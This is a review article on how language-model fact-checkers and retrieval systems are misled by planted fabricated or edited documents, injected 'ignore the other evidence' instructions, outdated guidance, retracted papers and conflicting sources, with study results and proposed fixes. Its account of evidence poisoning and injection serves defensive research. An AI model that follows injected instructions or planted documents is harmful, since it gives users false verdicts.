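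The researchers compared four kinds of poisoned documents. The first were fluent false passages written to persuade a language model, in the style of an earlier study called FakeGPT. The second followed PoisonedRAG and argued for a particular wrong label. The third, called adaptive tampering, were real news or institutional documents in which the researchers changed only the decisive details, such as a dose, date, name or cause. The fourth contained an injected instruction to ignore the other evidence and return a given label.

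Four checking methods received the same documents, and each ran on both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. Direct asks the model for a verdict in one step. RAFTS writes an argument for each side and then judges between them. SAFE splits the claim into facts and checks each one, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table shows accuracy averaged over these eight combinations of method and model, again calculated from the published results.

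| Kind of poison | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent false passages | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG style | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Edited genuine documents | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Injected instructions | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

Accuracy was only 51 percent without any poisoned documents, largely because the six labels are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues also used a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for a nearby label, such as 75 for "mostly true" when the answer is "true". The average score was 82 with genuine documents, about 66 with one edited document and 35 with three. One edited document often moved the verdict to a neighbouring label, while three frequently came close to reversing it.

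Edited documents did the most damage on average. They keep the structure, style and apparent source of the original, and nearly everything in them is true. A verifier that compares such a document with the others will find that they agree on almost everything except the fact that decides the claim. Wang and colleagues conclude that verifiers need to compare decisive facts across documents. This reveals a conflict, but the verifier must still decide which version is right.

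No method was best throughout. STEEL on GPT-5.4 resisted injected instructions well, scoring 53.9 percent with genuine documents and 42.8 percent when all three contained an injection. It scored only 6.3 percent with three edited documents, so a method can resist injected instructions and still be misled by false facts. SAFE, which splits claims much as agentic checkers do, fell from 49 to 17 percent on GPT-5.4 after one document was edited, because its checks on individual facts drew on the same false document.

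When all the documents were poisoned, RAFTS often did better than the other methods. But on GPT-5.4, one edited document cut its accuracy from 52 to 9 percent, while Direct fell only from 50 to 39. RAFTS's partial-credit score in that test was still 61, so most of its errors were closer to hedging than to a complete reversal. Testing the two methods only on genuine evidence would have shown almost no difference between them.

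Some verdicts stayed correct even when all three documents were false. The model may have learned the answer in training or detected an inconsistency in a passage, or the attack may not have affected the part of the claim that decides the label. This protection is weak, since for all four kinds of poison, average accuracy under full poisoning was below the roughly 17 percent expected from choosing among six labels at random.

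GPE replaces genuine documents with false ones, which makes each attack look somewhat stronger than it would if the false documents were only added. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the lost evidence. One false document out of three is also a larger share than one out of the ten or more that a system may read.

### Health questions

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested six models on health, a subject on which developers train models to resist misinformation. They used 49 questions about treatments, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, and gave the models one document at a time. The table shows how often GPT-5 gave the medically correct answer to a neutrally worded question.

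| Document given to GPT-5 | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Sound document | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Misleading document found on the web | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Sound document with its facts inverted | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| Document fabricated from scratch | 2.6% | 31.1% |

A single fabricated document made GPT-5 answer nearly every general health question incorrectly, though it could answer most of them correctly on its own. The other five models' accuracy also fell below 5 percent. All six did better on COVID-19 questions, possibly because developers paid particular attention to misinformation about the pandemic. The general questions include folk remedies such as duct tape for warts, which have attracted far less public debate.

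Fabricated documents did more damage than altered ones in the study by Amirshahi and colleagues, the opposite of the result in GPE. They suggest that a document written from scratch can be more fluent and confident than one that has to follow an existing text. The two studies used different questions, labels and methods of altering documents, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. In both studies, the most harmful documents were directly about the decisive point.

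Adding sound evidence helped, but accuracy recovered only when sound passages clearly outnumbered fabricated ones. On general health questions worded in line with the medical evidence, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7 percent of the time when given only a fabricated document. Adding a sound document raised the rate to 39 or 45 percent, depending on which document came first. GPT-4.1 was right on nearly every question when given eight sound passages and two fabricated ones, and on about 4 percent when those numbers were reversed.

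The wording of a question also affects accuracy. When the user implied the wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a doctor, GPT-4.1's accuracy without documents fell from 89 to 67 percent on general health questions. People who submit a false claim to a checker may well word it as if it were true. Giving the model a pool of mostly sound passages largely removed the drop in accuracy.

### When the truth has to be pieced together

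A planted document may have its greatest advantage when it states an answer directly and the genuine evidence only implies one. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks for AI agents. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No genuine document states the answer, but the agent can work it out from certification and delivery records, or from a separate set of payment and gate records. The test then adds a short trade-press review that names the wrong supplier.

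With that one document added, accuracy fell from 82 to 16 percent for GPT-5.4, from 96 to 26 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 89 to 1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All the genuine records were still there, and the agents could search up to 100 times. They often retrieved records that contradicted the review but still gave the review's answer. Telling them to verify what they found reduced the problem but did not solve it.

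*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose that refuting the false document takes *m* steps of checking, and that after seeing it the agent has a probability *s* of stopping before each step. Suppose also that the agent always answers correctly if it finishes and gives the false answer if it stops early. The probability of a false answer is then

$$P(\text{false})=1-(1-s)^m$$

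If an agent had a 20 percent chance of stopping before each of four steps, and gave the false answer whenever it stopped early, it would give the false answer 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). Allowing more searches would not help an agent that had already stopped. This model is simplified, and in some of the observed failures the agent had the refutation but did not use it.

These tasks involve answering a question rather than checking a claim, and they are designed so that finding the truth takes a lot of work. Many real claims are easier to check because a reliable source addresses them directly. But checking claims about totals, rankings or whether something has ever happened often requires piecing together information, and a page that simply states the result will look like the best evidence available.

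### How far the results carry over to real checkers

In all these experiments the researchers put the false documents where the verifier would find them. ADMIT and Fact2Fiction added text to offline collections, and GPE and the health study mostly gave documents directly to the model. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which studies attacks that alter the claim instead, argues that attacks on evidence often require control over sources that is hard to get when a checker searches the open web. Fact2Fiction, however, notes that AVeriTeC's document collections draw on 397,491 sources, including sites where anyone can publish. Both points are fair, but neither ADMIT nor Fact2Fiction tested whether a search engine would rank a false page above established outlets.

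The verifiers in ADMIT also saw only the text of each passage. A checker in actual use may know the publisher and date, which could help it discount an unknown website but could also lead it to give more weight to a false page on a respected site.

The choice of claims also affects the success rates. He et al. attacked only claims that each checker had first judged correctly, which ensures that the attack caused the errors, but the resulting percentages don't apply to all claims. DEFAME had correctly supported or refuted 269 of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, so a success rate of 42.4 percent means about 114 reversed verdicts, or 23 percent of the full set.

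In ADMIT, Wu and colleagues tested all 11 models on claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly. The other ten may already have been wrong on some of these claims, and those errors would count as successes for the attack. The selection can also lower the measured success rate, because it leaves out claims on which GPT-4o abstained, and the attack succeeded on 98 percent of those in the separate FEVER test. The true rate for a typical mix of claims could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

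Poor evidence can do similar damage without an attacker. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It was right on 81 percent with no documents, 87 percent with evidence chosen by human annotators, and 38 percent with documents returned by a basic keyword-based retriever. To measure how much harm the false content itself causes, researchers therefore need to compare planted documents with genuine ones that are equally unhelpful. Du and colleagues did this by replacing their synthetic articles with random genuine ones.

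## Outdated evidence

A genuine document can mislead a verifier once the facts it describes have changed. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a benchmark built from such changes. Annotators examined 304,671 edited Wikipedia sentences and found that about a third of the edits changed a fact. For each of those edits they wrote, where possible, one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds. For example, one edit raised the figure for worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so one claim put sales below 5 million and the other above. The benchmark also includes some invented revisions of FEVER evidence, for a total of 488,904 claim-sentence pairs.

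VitaminC tests whether a verifier changes its verdict when its evidence changes. A model trained on FEVER alone did so in 56 percent of cases, and in 86 percent after training on VitaminC as well. These models were small by today's standards, but researchers still use the data. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) drew 5,227 pairs from it in which the same claim changes label only because a number in the evidence changed.

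The verifier in VitaminC is given one version of a sentence at a time, and the correct label depends on that version. A verifier trained to rely on the sentence it is given will also return an outdated verdict when that sentence is old. A real retriever may return both versions, or only the old one, and a person or system then has to determine which version applies to the claim.

### A document's date and the period it covers

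A document's date is a poor guide to whether its content still applies. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A 1990 textbook explaining the doctrine stayed correct for more than thirty years, while one printed early in 2024 was out of date within months.

Database designers have long separated the two ideas. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes valid time, when a fact holds, and transaction time, when someone records it. A publication date is close to a transaction time. To use a document properly, a verifier needs its valid time, an interval *I*, and the time *t* that the claim is about. The document applies if

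$$t\in I$$

An old document can be the right evidence. President Buhari's 2020 speech, for instance, is not outdated for a claim about 2020. AVeriTeC restricts evidence to pages older than the claim, which prevents later information from leaking in but does not remove pages that were already out of date when someone made the claim.

### When an outdated document overturns a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often outdated documents cause errors. Its dataset contains 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One medical case is the once-standard advice to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally. Each item has a question, the current answer, the outdated answer, and a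 document supporting each answer.

Models have good reason to look up recent medical reversals. Twelve models correctly answered 88 to 100 percent of questions about 33 older reversals, but only 61 to 90 percent of questions about 87 recent ones. The two sets use different questions, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty.

The main measure is the poisoning rate, which covers only questions that a model gets right by itself. If $E_m$ is the set of questions that model *m* answers correctly without documents, the rate is

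$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_m(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^{*}\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the question, $d_i$ the outdated document, $\hat y_m$ the model's answer after reading it, and $y_i^{*}$ the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is no longer correct or is unclear. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents. Adding one outdated document per question overturned 74 of those answers, a poisoning rate of 89 percent. GPT-5.5 did much better in the other fields, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

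How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer depends heavily on the instructions. When Ahmed and colleagues gave two small models a plainly dated medical document without saying whether to trust it, the document overturned 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's. When they told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. Fact-checking systems generally tell a verifier to judge from the evidence, so the higher rates probably apply better to them, although the study used questions rather than claims.

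The next table gives poisoning rates for four open models that were told to follow the document. The documents in this test also had a heading that wrongly labeled them as the most current.

| Subject | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% | 85% | 66% | 91% |
| Law | 62% | 61% | 20% | 35% |
| Software | 35% | 25% | 29% | 17% |
| Platform policy | 54% | 41% | 42% | 41% |

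Larger models were not consistently safer. The models were able to use documents, but they followed whichever one they had. When six open models received the up-to-date medical document instead of the outdated one, none of their correct answers became wrong, and they corrected 97 to 100 percent of their errors.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Of the 53 questions it could answer without documents, it failed to give the current answer to 35 after reading the outdated recommendation, even though it labelled every one of those recommendations as superseded.

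Two features of the study probably raise these rates. Each document was a single recommendation with a year attached, whereas a real page often contains other hints about its age. The model also saw no competing document. A verifier that reads five passages may find the current guidance among them, but it then has to choose between that and the outdated guidance.

### Changing only the date of the question

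In the poisoning test, the outdated and up-to-date documents differ in content, so the test can't isolate how models handle time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document and question twice, changing only the date. One date fell while the rule was still in force, and the other fell after it had stopped applying.

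They measured the result as an applicability gap:

$$G_m=R_m(\text{valid})-R_m(\text{superseded})$$

$R_m$ is the share of questions to which the model gives the old answer. A perfect model would always give that answer while the rule was valid and never afterwards, so its gap would be 1. A model that ignored the date would have a gap of 0. In two other versions of the test, Ahmed and colleagues stated when the old rule stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

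| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only the dates of the document and the question, even the large models almost always gave the same answer before and after the change. When they were also given the date the rule ended, they switched answers nearly every time. The low scores in the dates column are partly unavoidable, because a document from 2015 and a question from 2025 don't show whether anything changed in between. With the end date, the task is close to comparing two dates. So the large models' main problem is missing information, and the small ones also have trouble using it.

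In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) studied corrigenda, the notices that the European Union publishes to correct mistakes in its laws. For instance, the French text of one directive said that employers must keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and asked which applied. They chose the corrected wording 53 percent of the time, close to chance, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage also had its date and a label saying whether it came from the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models were right 99 to 100 percent of the time and the smallest 65 percent. The labels made this test easy, and Gracia co-founded a company that works on the problem, but the result agrees closely with that of Ahmed and colleagues.

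Ahmed and colleagues also checked that the large models' answers depend on the date information. They took a model's internal state at the position of the question's date from a run in which the rule was still valid, and copied it into a run in which the rule had ended. This moved the answer strongly back towards the old rule. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also help the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to make comparisons. This part of the study used at most 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already behaved as expected on them.

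### Ranking newer documents higher

The simplest repair is to favour recent documents before the verifier reads anything. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a second step that reorders the passages a retriever has found. It takes the four passages most similar to the question and scores each by

$$\text{score}=\frac{\cos(q,d)+r}{2}+\frac{u}{10}$$

The recency term $r$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and $u$ is 1 if the passage contains explicit wording about supersession and 0 otherwise. In an index that runs from 2000 to 2025, being five years newer adds 0.5 × 5/25 = 0.1 to a passage's score, the same as a 0.2 increase in cosine.

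The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, re-ranking lowered the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. This gain was modest, as the share only fell from 61–70 percent to 53–61 percent. Results were far better in an idealised version of the test, in which the current document always had a correct date. There, a recency rule cut GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none.

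Removing the dates eliminated most of the benefit. Three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and the fourth got slightly worse, but none of these changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document and did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

Web pages often have misleading dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, point out that fixing a typo can reset a page's "last updated" date while its content stays the same. They also found that language models favour recent dates without being told to. They took lists of 100 passages that a model had ranked by relevance, added invented publication dates, and had the model rank them again. The top passage was dated 1926, and each passage below it was dated one year later, up to 2025 for the last.

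All seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, moved passages that looked newer up the ranking. One passage rose 95 places, but most changes were small, averaging 2 to 5 places depending on the model. The larger models moved passages less. None of these models is recent, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones, but any system that uses a recency formula would have the same bias.

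A rule that prefers the newest document will also prefer a newly published false one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) includes this case in a small synthetic test of 60 workplace policies, each with four successive versions. For 18 of the policies, there is also a recent chat message that states a wrong value. Ranking by similarity alone returned a superseded version for 35 percent of questions about the current policy. Adding a recency score cut that to 6.7 percent, but only 60 percent of the answers were right. Xu doesn't break down the remaining errors, but the false messages probably caused many of them, because recency favours them over the real policy.

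Xu's full method also scores the authority of each source, so that an official database counts for more than a chat message. In this test, the authority score raised the share of superseded answers from 1.7 percent to 13.3 percent, probably because the authoritative documents were often the older ones.

Age-based scores also have the opposite fault of marking down old documents that are still accurate. In Xu's method, a document's freshness halves every 30 days while it is valid and drops to a fixed 0.05 once it has expired. After about 130 days, a valid document therefore scores lower than an expired one, since $2^{-130/30}\approx 0.05$. A different half-life would change when this happens but not prevent it, and no single half-life suits both exchange rates and constitutional law.

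### Keeping track of versions

Software manuals and statutes come in versions, which a system can use instead of dates. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. One of its components gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1. When somebody asks about the default value of this setting in version 2.0, an ordinary retriever ranks the correct page, the one for 2.0, last of seven. The later pages all describe the setting, so they match the question better than the 2.0 page, which doesn't mention the setting because it didn't exist yet.

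VersionRAG stores documents in a graph that links each document to its versions in order, and each version to its text. It infers from the question which version the user means and searches only that version's text. It also compares each version with the next and stores the differences as separate entries, so it can answer questions such as when a feature first appeared, even if no page records when it was added.

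Stuhlmann and colleagues tested the system on 869 questions about software and 547 about five amended British statutes. It answered up to 94.4 percent of the software questions correctly. Tracking versions added 21 to 47 points over ordinary retrieval, and storing the changes helped further with questions about those changes. A simple filter on version labels scored 85.5 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for the graph without its stored changes, so the graph itself mattered less.

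A reader who uses Python 3.8 needs the 3.8 documentation, even if another version's page is newer. Sorting by date would not reliably find it, because Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10.

Version graphs suit an archive in which every document belongs to a known series. News reports and blog posts have no version numbers or official successors, and claims seldom specify which version of the facts they refer to. Version graphs are therefore most useful to fact-checkers for checking claims about laws, standards and other texts with an official history.

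### Retiring a fact

A supersession record works on single facts instead of whole documents. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a commercial system that Yadav develops for AI agents. MemStrata breaks each new statement into a subject, a relation and a value, then looks for a current record with the same subject and relation. If the values match, the new statement is a duplicate. If they differ, the system closes the old record and links it to the new one.

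One of Yadav's examples is a program whose session timeout changes from 1,800 seconds to 3,600. Suppose that the first value arrived on 3 March and the second on 10 June. The records would then look like this:

| Record | Subject and relation | Value | Valid from | Valid to | Superseded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session timeout is | 1,800 seconds | 3 March | 10 June | Record 2 |
| 2 | Session timeout is | 3,600 seconds | 10 June | | |

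A question about the current timeout now retrieves only record 2. Record 1 remains in the store, so the system could in principle also answer a question about April, though Yadav hasn't tested this.

The system needs an explicit rule because similarity can't detect a contradiction. Changing 1,800 to 3,600 contradicts a sentence but leaves its other words intact, while an accurate paraphrase may change most of the words. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, the average cosine similarity to the original statement was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for duplicates.

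Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 short scenarios in which a value changes. When required to answer, a model with ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the type of change, compared with 0 to 3 percent with MemStrata. The design of the comparison favours MemStrata, because only the order in which the undated statements arrived showed which was current, and ordinary retrieval did not use that order.

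The rule fails when a fact has several valid values at once. If a singer is recorded as a Colombian citizen and later as a Spanish citizen, both records may be true, but the rule would retire the first because they share a subject and relation. Yadav's tests used sentences with only one changeable value. On messier sentences, including some with several values, the share the system handled correctly fell from about 97 percent to about 44 percent.

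Order of arrival is also an unreliable guide to which value is newer. If a web crawler collects a 2025 page on Monday and a 2015 page on Tuesday, the older value replaces the newer one. A planted falsehood that arrives last also replaces the true value. This does more damage than a recency score, which leaves the true document in the ranking, where a verifier may still read it. The replacement rule removes the true value from ordinary searches. A safer version would use the dates on which facts took effect and accept a replacement only from a source entitled to make it, such as the court or agency that issued the original legal rule.

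Showing a model outdated facts along with current ones may not help. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when the history of changes was given as records marked with their periods of validity, and 79 of 81 when it was written as ordinary prose. The paper's explanation is that the records put old values back in front of the model. A fact-checker can't delete those values, because it needs them to check claims about the past, so it has to select only the record that matches the date of the claim.

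### Retracted papers

Outdated evidence should be easiest to identify in scientific papers, because journals publish a dated notice when they retract a paper and the Retraction Watch database collects these notices. Yet Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that 79 percent of these have no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

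Wikipedia also cites retracted papers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 such citations in the English edition. About half were added before the retraction, and another 20 percent were added afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or added a warning in the main text, not just in the reference list. Flagging by a bot was associated with faster correction, while citations of papers that are widely cited in academic work took longer to correct. Verifiers that use Wikipedia as their corpus will retrieve some of these passages.

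Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that language models rarely mention retractions unprompted. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Asking a language model directly whether a paper has been retracted helps only a little. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models without web access about 161 well-known retracted papers, giving them the titles and abstracts. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18 percent as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 12 percent. The models wrongly labelled about 0.1 percent of sound papers as retracted.

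Chatbots wrongly labeled many more papers as retracted in a study reported in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of references that included 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, who has had an exceptional number of papers retracted. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's intact papers but only about 4.5 percent of papers by other people named J. Boldt, which suggests that they judged partly by the author's reputation.

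Web search doesn't guarantee that an AI tool will recognise a retracted paper. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. When asked only for an overview of a topic, the nine tools each presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

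The remedy is to check a paper's retraction status in a database instead of relying on the model. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, correctly marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's random sample. Consensus, one of the tools that did badly, has since added retraction data from several sources. According to a report by MIT Technology Review in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning in June 2025, but only five in a new test that August.

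A lookup catches only the retracted paper itself. A news story or review that repeats the finding has no retraction notice of its own, so a verifier would have to trace the finding back to its source. A retraction also doesn't prove that the finding is false, since a plagiarised result, for example, may be accurate. Across the 12,651 apparent matches behind Gracia's estimate for peS2o, the retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27 percent, plagiarism for 11 percent, duplicate publication for 10 percent, and fabricated or falsified data for 7 percent. If a claim's only support is a retracted paper, the appropriate verdict is usually "not enough information" rather than "refuted".

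## Sources that disagree without an attack

When retrieved documents disagree, a verifier has to work out why, because the right response depends on the cause. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted disagreements in Google search results by type and described how to answer each type appropriately. The table adapts their scheme to fact-checking and adds a row for partisan or selective documents, which they don't treat separately.

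| Cause | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | The biggest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta is the busiest by passengers | Give the answer for each meaning |
| Experts differ | Small studies found benefits from intermittent fasting for people with diabetes, while other guidance advises them against it | Describe the positions neutrally |
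| One source erred | A page dates the release of season 5 of *Prison Break* to 30 May 2017, the day it ended, when it began on 4 April | Disregard the error and give the answer |
| A document is partisan or selective | A campaign page might report that crime fell by a tenth last year and leave out that it had doubled the year before | Keep the facts and find the missing context |
| The facts changed | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage, depending on when they were written | Use the figure for the date of the claim |

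### When to report a dispute instead of a verdict

In the first two rows, forcing a true-or-false label can be a mistake. The claim that Hartsfield-Jackson is the world's biggest airport is true by passenger numbers but false by area, so either "supported" or "refuted" would mislead some readers. "Not enough information" is also wrong, because the documents settle the claim under either meaning. The verifier should return two verdicts and explain which meaning each applies to.

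Competent sources disagree about whether fasting is good for people with diabetes, so the accurate verdict on that claim is that the evidence conflicts. Cattan and colleagues separate this case from the one about airports by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. Someone can accept both statements about airports, but not that fasting is both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

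A verifier should report a dispute only if the sources still disagree after it has matched them on meaning, date and definition, and if more than one of them is in a position to know. The *Prison Break* pages contradict each other, but one of them is wrong, so calling the date disputed would misinform the reader. If a contradiction between two pages were enough, anyone could also turn "supported" into "disputed" by publishing one contrary page.

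### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Benchmarks such as FEVER are built on the assumption that their evidence corpus is consistent, so annotators can stop once they find a sentence that settles a claim. To test that assumption, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built CLAIRE, an agent that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 facts drawn at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia, and human checkers confirmed real contradictions for 23 of them.

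That is 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.0 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article says he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from prominent articles. About 55 percent were numerical, and in 42 percent of those the two figures differed by one unit, often a year. Even a one-year error, which may not matter to most readers, is enough to reverse the verdict on a claim about a date.

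These contradictions carry over into the benchmarks. Other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3 percent of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses tables as evidence, and 4.0 percent of the answers in AmbigQA, a question-answering benchmark. For example, one FEVEROUS claim concerns a French nobleman who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year he was born.

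This is a problem for the gold label, the reference answer against which a benchmark scores a system. For a claim *c* like this one, the corpus contains two sets of evidence, $E_1$ and $E_2$, from which even a perfect verifier *V* would reach opposite verdicts:

$$V(c,E_1)=\text{supported}\qquad V(c,E_2)=\text{refuted}$$

The gold label then depends on which evidence the annotator happened to find. A system that reads only the table returns "refuted" and is marked wrong, even though it read its evidence correctly. A system that finds both pages and reports the contradiction is also marked wrong, despite being the most thorough. A gap of a point or two between strong systems on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of which is better. Original sources can settle the facts about the duchy, but a label based on one Wikipedia passage may not match them.

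Some mismatches are not contradictions. One Wikipedia article values the five-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money and another at $1.70, a difference the annotators attributed to possible rounding. Automatic detectors often make mistakes with rounding, translated titles and people who share a name. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, the detector CLAIRE would rate the contradicted one as more suspicious about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It is more useful as an aid to people. In a small study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

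### When retrieval is worse than no retrieval

Contradictions in an encyclopedia are mostly honest mistakes, but political discussion also contains opinion, omission and slant. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such documents can make a verifier perform worse than it would with no documents. Its benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated. The evidence is 16,331 documents from the discussion site Reddit, which ordinary users wrote with no verifier in mind.

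Zeng and colleagues sorted the posts by having GPT-4 judge each claim from one post at a time. They called a post supporting if GPT-4 reached PolitiFact's verdict (16 percent of posts), misleading if it reached the opposite one (11 percent), and unrelated if the post had no bearing on the claim (73 percent). They then tested eight models on the claims, with a warning in every prompt that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives accuracy for four of the models and the average for all eight, calculated from the published results.

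| Model | No documents | Top post | Top five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 65% | 66% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 70% | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 64% | 63% | 63% | 33% |
| Average of all eight | 65% | 62% | 60% | 36% |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than without any. The retriever returned a misleading post for 21 percent of claims when it fetched one post, and at least one misleading post for 45 percent when it fetched five.

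Zeng and colleagues chose the posts in the last column because they had misled GPT-4, so that result is partly built into the test. However, the posts also misled models from other developers, and GPT-4o lost less accuracy than any other model except the very small OLMo-1B. The columns for ordinary retrieval don't have this problem, but they only show what happens when the corpus is all Reddit, with no official statistics or news reports to set against the posts. The models may also have seen some of PolitiFact's verdicts in training, which would raise their scores without documents. RAGuard therefore shows that retrieval can be worse than no retrieval, but not that it usually is. Newer models can still be affected, as Usmanova and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

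The model's individual errors were fairly simple. In one, it treated a post as refuting a claim when the post only expressed doubt and offered no evidence. In another, it compared a claim about 2010 with a post about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as if both described the same period. On a sample of 64 cases, two people with little knowledge of politics judged claims better with the posts than without them, and two with doctorate-level expertise did about equally well either way. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that it was possible to read the posts correctly.

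RAGuard requires a definite verdict on every claim, whereas AVeriTeC has a separate label for conflicting evidence. Either approach can be right. If PolitiFact has established that a claim is false, a Reddit user who believes it doesn't make the matter disputed. But Zeng and colleagues left claims with intermediate ratings such as "half true" out of RAGuard, so it can't show whether a model recognises a claim that is neither simply true nor false.

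### Recognising why sources disagree

Cattan and colleagues tested that kind of recognition directly. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 search queries with about nine web pages each, and trained annotators recorded whether and why the pages disagreed. Only five queries involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most false pages out of the top results. However, they chose their queries from datasets known for other kinds of conflict, so the count does not estimate how common false pages are.

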